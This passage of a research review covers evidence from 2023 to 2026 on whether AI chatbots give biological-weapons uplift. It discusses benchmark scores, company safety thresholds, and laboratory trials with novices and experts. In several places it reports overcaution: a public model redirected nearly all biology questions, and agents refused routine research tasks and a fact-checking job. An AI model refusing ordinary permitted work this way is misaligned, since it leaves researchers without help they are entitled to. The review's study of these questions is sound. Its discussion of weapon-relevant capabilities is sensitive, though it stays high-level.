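They first examined the claim that chatbots help people find information and plan. The MIT exercise had not compared chatbots with the internet, and the RAND and OpenAI studies had found no significant uplift. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but had not fully published its methods. Gryphon Scientific had taken part in the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic studies, so the evidence came from a narrow group of people.

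Peppin and colleagues then argued that getting information is only an early step towards an attack. They knew of no study linking information from a chatbot to success at the later, physical steps. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide had the necessary skills and access to materials.

History offers some support for this view. Mouton and colleagues found that 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years, or about 0.02%, used a biological weapon, and at least half of those 36 killed nobody. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how much dangerous material people could already find with a quick internet search. If instructions have been available for years and attacks are still this rare, something other than a lack of instructions is probably holding attackers back.

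The review also covered biological design tools, AI models trained on data such as protein or gene sequences. Peppin and colleagues found no known case of anyone using one to cause real harm. The tools made unexpected errors, lacked data on dangerous agents, and required skilled users with laboratories. Any danger from these tools would come mainly from states and highly trained people.

The argument about later steps is stronger than the argument from the trials. Peppin and colleagues criticised the early studies for their small samples and incomplete methods, yet concluded from them that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. Studies that could miss a fourfold effect cannot support that conclusion. Much of the disagreement was about the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues wanted good evidence of danger before governments devoted so much effort to it, while OpenAI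 worried more about tests missing a danger.

### Models that had already moved on

The most common reply to the sceptics was that the trials had tested old models. RAND used chatbots from summer 2023, and OpenAI used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. By the time the sceptics' review appeared, OpenAI had released early versions of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Peppin and colleagues reported OpenAI's assessment that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI still called the risk limited, because the model could not replace the hands-on skills that novices lacked.

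Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a survey in which 46 experts predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but later tests showed that it had already done so.

This reply contradicts Peppin and colleagues less than it might seem to, because they wrote only about existing models, called the harm "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and asked for continued testing. It does mean their conclusion could quickly become outdated. A careful trial takes months to run and publish, so its results usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

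At the end of 2024, the prevailing view was that public chatbots gave a would-be attacker little beyond what was already on the internet. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had reached that conclusion in January, for reasons similar to RAND's. Most published assessments also treated laboratory skill as the main obstacle for novices. People disagreed more about how long these limits would last.

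*AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described work that might help to answer that. Since July, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had been studying how GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, could assist people with standard laboratory tasks such as keeping cells alive. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January, judged that AI's effect on weapons development remained unclear, partly because governments and companies keep key evidence secret. But it noted that models had improved substantially since May 2024 on tests of biological weapons expertise, and warned that large-scale risks from near-future models were becoming harder to rule out. Later that year, some developers said the same about their own models.

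## 2025: models outscore experts and companies can no longer rule out serious help

### A test of what to do when an experiment fails

Sceptics had argued that a lack of laboratory skill would stop novices even if chatbots gave them good instructions. In April 2025 a team mainly from SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark that covers part of that skill. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. More than two thirds include an image.

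SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 specialists submitted more than 500 questions for the test, drawing on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

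A virologist may know some methods well and others hardly at all, so SecureBio asked the virologists who took the test to name their areas of expertise and gave each of them questions only from those areas. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person was given, and o3 outscored 94% of them. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #52* reported that all but one of the leading models outperformed the human experts.

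Specialists got nearly four in five questions wrong in their own fields. This may be because an answer counted as correct only if it matched what a few other virologists had agreed on, and laboratories differ in how they do things. SecureBio suggests that models are good at finding this consensus because they have learned from papers, forums and patents across the whole field. In practice, a virologist with a failed experiment would usually consult several colleagues. The test therefore shows that o3 could outscore a specialist working alone, but does not show that it could outscore a research group. In a few cases, several models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and SecureBio has begun to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

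The result weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, because some of what virologists learn by practice can evidently be put into words. It does not show that a novice could carry out the advice or would know enough to describe the problem. SecureBio replies that tutorials and AI models can help a beginner progress until they get stuck, which is when VCT-style advice becomes useful. That is plausible, but the test did not measure it. The VCT also does not measure danger directly, because it covers standard methods that scientists use every day for beneficial research.

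### Later scores, and how far they are from a measure of risk

Models have continued to improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on the VCT, more than twice the experts' average. Anthropic also used four sets of tasks from LAB-Bench, a benchmark by the research organisation FutureHouse, covering figure interpretation, laboratory protocols, DNA sequence manipulation and molecular cloning plans. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, fell well short of the human baseline on figure interpretation but came close on the other three. Opus 4.6 exceeded the baseline on all four.

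Scores this high make a benchmark less useful. Epoch AI found that the public benchmarks companies most often reported had all quickly become saturated, meaning that leading models scored near the top and the tests could hardly distinguish between them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), examined individual tasks with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. Many tasks did not help to rank the models, as happens when every model answers correctly, but recent models had improved most on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. An average score can therefore stay flat while models improve on these tasks.

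Even an informative benchmark measures only one early part of the risk. This is the main theme of a review of hundreds of papers by Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence. Turner (2026) writes in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that the review examines what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. It draws on benchmarks, trials with people, DNA-order screening and company safety policies, because no single kind of study is enough to connect test results to real-world risk.

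A VCT score of 48.3% does not measure how much the model would raise a novice's chance of completing a weapon, or how many novices would try. Anthropic also says that it does not know how skilled the attackers would be, and that experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is. GovAI proposes starting instead from the obstacles an attacker would face. Its researchers identified three technical barriers that make an engineered epidemic by a lone attacker very unlikely, then asked which AI abilities would be a sign that those barriers were weakening.

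### The companies' thresholds

The companies had to make decisions without such an estimate. Their main tool is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that a company defines in advance and at which it has said it will add safeguards. The company tests each new model and adds the safeguards if the model has reached the threshold or might have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an emerging consensus among its members on a core threshold for biology.

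The table quotes or closely paraphrases the companies' thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and safety, published when the model is released. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which companies group with biological ones as "CBRN".

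| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon" | CB-2: could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
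| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1: gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level |

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish novices who want a known weapon from experts who want a new one. The forum post *AI and biological risk* treats OpenAI's two levels as equivalent to the two that Anthropic used in 2025. Google DeepMind's definition instead refers to the resulting harm, so applying it requires estimating how attackers would behave. None of the three definitions contains a number, so each company decides how much help is "meaningful" or how much harm is "severe".

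### The decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which included filters to block help with CBRN weapons and stronger security against theft of the model. The company said it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 could help people with a basic science or engineering background build such weapons, but it did not claim that the model could do so. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under its ordinary protections.

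Much of the evidence came from a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic gave one group basic internet resources and another group the same resources plus Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% and the Opus 4 group scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. The company had set its threshold for this test at 2.8 times, equivalent to a score of 70%.

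Opus 4 was therefore below the threshold, but not clearly below it. The 63% had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 50% to 76%:

50 ÷ 25 = 2.0 times

76 ÷ 25 ≈ 3.0 times

The threshold lies inside this range, even without allowing for error in the control group's score. People using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points, so the top of their range would be an uplift of only about 2.1 times. Based on these figures, Anthropic could reasonably rule out a result above the threshold for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

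Staff from the consultancy Deloitte who had biosecurity experience questioned Opus 4 at length and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would prevent many attackers from succeeding. In the planning trial, every participant with Opus 4 made at least one critical error.

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first system OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI called the rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It rated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way in August. Within three months, two leading companies had added safeguards, though neither had shown that its model could give this kind of help.

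### Why failing to rule it out was enough

A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much use to someone building a weapon, so a low score on these knowledge tests is evidence that the model is safe. Once a model does well on all of them, the company no longer has that evidence. The high scores don't prove that the model is dangerous, though, because it might still be of little use in a real project.

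The argument for acting at that point is that safeguards cost much less than the harm they might prevent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $10 billion in expected harm if the model could help a novice. They would be worth having if the chance that it could were above 0.1%. A company that waited for the chance to exceed 50% would often save a little money but would occasionally allow a disaster.

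Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they lacked good evidence of safety, which reversed the burden of proof that Peppin and colleagues proposed in 2024.

No experiment can rule out harmful help completely. A company that takes the standard literally would have to restrict every capable model, so it needs to decide in advance how much doubt is too much. Anthropic tried to do this with its threshold of 2.8 times, but it added the protections at 2.53. The decision was defensible given the margin of error, though an outsider could not have predicted it from the threshold alone.

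### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of a later system card, reports that the new version puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. For known weapons, Anthropic rated the risk from individuals or small groups with limited resources "very low but not negligible" because its safeguards would block most of the help. For novel weapons, it considered better-resourced groups, such as teams with expert backing. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help them much, but called the risk "low" with substantial uncertainty.

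These ratings depend on safeguards as well as the model. In August, Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on biological risk. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months in work by contractors, across 133 million exchanges.

Judging whether models could help create novel weapons became harder with each release. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for April's Claude Mythos Preview, a model would reach CB-2 if it could significantly help well-resourced attackers create and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly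 help well-resourced attackers, which is close to the April definition of CB-2.

Anthropic then changed its threshold for novel weapons. The contents page of its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the update, and by September the company was describing CB-2 in terms of replacing rare experts. That seems a harder standard to meet than significantly helping a team. The new wording may better describe what limits such projects, but revising a threshold while its models are approaching it invites suspicion that the company is trying to avoid it.

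Anthropic said it held its September judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Later that month it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* identifies a bias in this kind of reasoning. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole process of making a weapon, which it cannot ethically test, to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but it needs to find only one step at which the model is still poor to conclude that it has not. So the burden of proof that Anthropic accepted for known weapons in 2025 has partly shifted back for novel ones. Anthropic still added stronger biology safeguards to the public version of Mythos 5, but at its own discretion. The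 post proposes intermediate warning levels tied to things a company can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often they have to correct it.

Outsiders have been able to check little of this. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but objected that the conclusion rested on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also thought that one automated test might underestimate the model, because human participants received an estimated two to ten times as many resources. Anthropic had given outside organisations access to a near-final model to study other dangers, but disclosed no outside assessment for biology.

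### The judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released its next model in two versions on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on biology and hacking and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

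*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Participants used the model to write research reports in two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model often cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

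The model therefore saved far more time than its predecessor, but its scientific judgement remained poor. Anthropic gave more weight to the poor judgement, which fits a threshold about replacing rare experts. An expert team with good judgement might care more about the time saved, since it could discard the model's bad ideas itself.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what higher number would have changed its mind. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, causing a sudden jump in what they can do, and he doubts these tests would catch it in advance. Each model looks like a modest improvement on the last, so a company that mainly compares successive models may never see a reason to stop. His objection is strongest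 if new tools or methods can remove a weakness after release, because a test before release would measure the model without them.

### Too cautious or too late

Precautions against misuse also restrict legitimate scientists. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these redirections by about 85%, mainly for everyday health and educational questions. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. It defended the original restrictions on the grounds that the model could give a malicious person significant uplift.

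LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones, so their refusals hindered researchers without reliably stopping misuse. Similarly, when Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject, and he finished the checking himself.

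The opposite criticism is that the companies acted too late. By SecureBio's later measurements, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already outperformed the median virologist in February 2024, 15 months before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model. Nobody knew this at the time because the test did not yet exist. If expert troubleshooting is dangerous in the wrong hands, the public had access to a dangerous capability for more than a year before any company responded. No known attack followed, which is mildly reassuring, but a biological project could take longer than that and might fail for other reasons.

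SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* applies the same concern to future models. Biological abilities are harder to observe and measure than hacking abilities, so companies and governments may have to improvise a response after a model has become dangerous. The two criticisms are compatible, because a company with crude filters and crude tests can block too many harmless questions and still miss a dangerous ability.

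## Trials with people in biology, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, researchers began to test directly how much AI helps with laboratory work by giving untrained people real equipment and watching how far they got.

### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a biology lab. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Over about three days, each tried to make laboratory bacteria produce a particular protein, which is routine work for a trained biologist.

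On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* calls the results consistent with uplift, but if o1 had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this favourable to o1 about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had finished. The count for the internet group is unclear, because the paper gives a total of three but describes only one additional success, which would make two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so some of the successes may be partly due to that help.

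While designing the pilot, the scientists tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and speech. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The final setup with o1 seemed to solve that problem, but volunteers lost time searching its long answers for what they needed.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with 153 participants. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the trial's main methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science.

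In a randomized trial, 77 people had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 had the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Three "core" tasks represented producing a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and making a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The other two were handling small volumes of liquid and measuring genetic material.

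Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. Before being randomly assigned to a group, everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. Both groups could read online forums but could not post on them or ask other people for help.

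The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals were less likely to hide an effect than in RAND's 2024 study.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

### What four successes against five can establish

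Nine people succeeded in total. If models made no difference, at least four of the nine would be in the model group by chance about 76% of the time (P = 0.759), so the main result is not evidence that models helped.

The trial could still have missed a substantial effect. The internet group had five successes, so the model group would have needed 13, a success rate about 2.6 times as high, for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like this would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

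The researchers chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The model group had four successes, far fewer than the roughly 31 the researchers had assumed or the 21 implied by the experts' and forecasters' prediction. The trial is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as many specialists expected from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

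The Los Alamos scientists had recommended choosing tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, because an easy task leaves no room to measure improvement. But in the Active Site trial, hardly anyone finished even with AI, so researchers had few successes to compare.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

More people completed the individual tasks, so these provide more information. Active Site's account gives the share of each group that succeeded:

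| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was for growing cells (P = 0.059), where people with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 with models grew the cells, compared with 40 of 64 without them, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for their number. This comparison also leaves out people who gave up, and having a model may have affected who did.

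To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and completion of all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, a factor of 1.32 would mean fewer than two extra successes among 77 people.

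Both intervals are wide enough to include no effect or some harm, although the model's estimated probability of a benefit on a typical task was 85.5%. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. It suggests a modest benefit, but a new trial would have to confirm it.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. At 21 of the 22 steps (16 of 17 in Active Site's summary), a larger share of the model group got that far. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. The researchers estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people progress further.

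Anyone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps, so the 22 steps are not independent pieces of evidence. Models helped more people to start, and that early lead would also show up in the counts for later steps. The lead could still matter outside a trial. A novice who had got further by week eight might have finished in week twelve, or might have stayed stuck at the final step.

### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

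Among the novices who had only the internet, 55% managed to grow cells, even though many specialists had expected a lack of tacit knowledge to be the main obstacle. Growing cells seemed a good test of this because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that some practical skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

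Assembling DNA went worse, although much of the difficulty was working out which materials to use. Models often recommended the wrong ones. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no faster to request the right ones.

SecureBio and RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also reports that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If wrong advice was a large part of the reason for the 2025 result, the same trial with newer models might show more uplift.

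Some participants also made little use of the models, with total use ranging from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model diagnose it. But those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

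Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overestimate how much models help novices, because experts write the questions and describe problems more precisely than a novice could. They add that more proficient users might have gained more than their participants did.

### On a screen, novices with models beat experts

A study of computer-based ("in silico") tasks, also published in February 2026, found a much larger effect with some of the same models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as philosophy and English, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one longer task,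 with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

The researchers reported that novices with models were 4.16 times "more accurate" than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, an increase by a factor of about 3.5. Even with models, novices got most of these difficult questions wrong.

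Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts working without AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3% and experts 31.0%. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% while novices with models scored 25.3%. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these comparisons may partly reflect how long each group could work.

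The models often scored higher without a human. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices helped by models. People must have failed to get the models' best answers or replaced some of them with worse ones. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but some novices had found questions from it online.

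On one long virology task, models gave no advantage. People without models averaged 58.2% and people with them averaged 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had received the key scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this turned the task from finding the right source into interpreting it. If so, models may have helped on other tasks largely by finding and selecting information. The result is also less reliable because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

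About 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. That is worrying, but most of the questions came from scientific tests, which a safeguard against weapons should arguably let through. The study's main weakness is that its written results come from only ten participants, who each answered many questions, so it remains uncertain how well the findings apply to other novices.

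### Why answers did not become experiments

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their headline numbers suggest. A written question needs one right answer, but a laboratory project needs many right decisions in a row. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project depends on three decisions, each as hard as one of Zhang and colleagues' questions. The chance of getting all three right would be:

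without models: 5% × 5% × 5% ≈ 0.01%

with models: 17% × 17% × 17% ≈ 0.5%

With the model, success would be about 39 times as likely, but about 199 in 200 attempts would still fail. Real laboratory decisions are often easier than this, and people can try again. However, a failed experiment may take days and may not show which decision was wrong.

When novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were completely sure of an answer, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without. In a laboratory, a novice who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check it before spending a week on it.

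Test questions also come with the problem already described. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, explains that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Tests that use charts and pictures chosen for scientific papers may miss these difficulties. OpenAI's new benchmark therefore tests how well models interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks.

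Choosing what to do next appears to be harder for models than interpreting what has already happened. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested models on 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. (It is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.) The researchers gave each model the information the laboratory had at the time, required it to commit to the next step, and checked its choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria.

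The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist could give such a hint without realizing it, but a novice usually could not give one at all.

A September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that professional scientists, too, get less help from AI in the laboratory than at their desks, although they use it heavily. The journalist Hall describes the report in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

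### Company trials with trained biologists

AI companies have run most of the trials with experts, and these trials have tested written plans. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, describes a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefence, each had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. Some had only the internet, and others had a Claude model with its safeguards removed or, in the earlier groups, a previous Claude model.

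Anthropic scored the protocols on a 96-point scale and also counted "critical failures", errors that would each make the whole procedure fail. There were 18 possible critical failures, and Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as a notable result.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
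| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best one contained two critical failures. Users of Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than users of the older Opus 4.5. This may be because they had three days instead of four to use their 16 hours, but with groups this small it may also be chance.

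The lower average meant that the plans had fewer errors left to find and fix. It did not show that any of them would have worked, because one critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure. A biologist might discover some of the errors by testing each stage in a laboratory, which a written exercise cannot measure. Anthropic also warns that even experts would find a perfect protocol hard to carry out.

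In a second exercise, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological attack, and outside experts graded the plans. No plan was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed. Graders noticed that the model sometimes developed a biologist's unworkable ideas further without objecting.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, to work with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, which meant rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer.

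Most of these specialists produced plans they considered largely feasible, whereas the biologists without weapons expertise did not. This suggests that expertise still decided the outcome, and Anthropic calls the model "a powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities". However, the specialists judged plans they had helped write, while independent graders judged the other biologists' plans. The specialists might also have written such plans without AI, so the feasibility of their plans does not show how much AI helped them.

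### Generalists with AI help against specialists

In September 2026, Anthropic used a defensive problem to test whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace rare expertise. Five biologists with doctoral-level training each worked with a person skilled in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

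The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Expertise still helped specialists notice that combining certain genes had a drawback the model had not mentioned. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

Anthropic and its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The exercise had only five teams, and all of them used AI, so it cannot show how much of that was due to the model. The generalists might have done nearly as well with a good search engine and 16 hours. Their teammates' skill with language models may also have helped, since untrained users in earlier trials often failed to get the best answers from the models.

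Anthropic also asked some of its research fellows with scientific backgrounds to try to design a dangerous agent. Reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. Across the exercises with Mythos 5.1, the company observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. None of these exercises went beyond a written plan.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

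After the Active Site results appeared, some people who work on biosecurity argued that novices were the wrong group to test. Trained people know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should be able to use a model's new abilities before novices can. By the time a novice with a model can finish a difficult biology project, people with partial training may have been using the same help for years. A company that waits for novices to succeed would then add its safeguards too late.

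Two past cases give this objection some support. Aum's chief biologist was a trained virologist, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence scientist. The exercises with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 suggest that models can save such experts time and fill gaps in their knowledge.

The usual reply is that novices vastly outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder with a biological weapon if they could. A population of 300 million would include 300 such people, but a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would be expected to include only 0.2. Novices would therefore account for most successful attacks unless each willing expert were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each willing novice:

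300 ÷ 0.2 = 1,500

A project with several stages can produce an advantage that large. If an expert is ten times as likely as a novice to pass each stage, the expert's overall advantage is 1,000-fold after three stages and 10,000-fold after four. Sandberg and Nelson's model of biological attacks works the same way. The reply also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to commit mass murder. The anthrax case does not disprove this, but even a single case is reason to be wary of relying on the 0.2 figure.

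About 6% of the novices in the Active Site trial completed the three core tasks, although they had a fully equipped laboratory, all the materials and eight weeks of paid time. About half of the participants were studying a biological science. An ordinary person who wanted to make a weapon would start with none of these advantages and would face further stages that the trial left out, including obtaining the materials and combining the separate tasks into one project. With mid-2025 models, people with some training therefore seem the more immediate concern. The number of potential novice attackers becomes more important as models or better tools remove the remaining obstacles.

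There is less evidence that experts gain more than novices. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts improved more than students, but the experts also had a less restricted model. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people may simply miss errors outside their own field. No trial has compared novices and experts on the same laboratory tasks with the same models, and the published laboratory trials have tested only novices.

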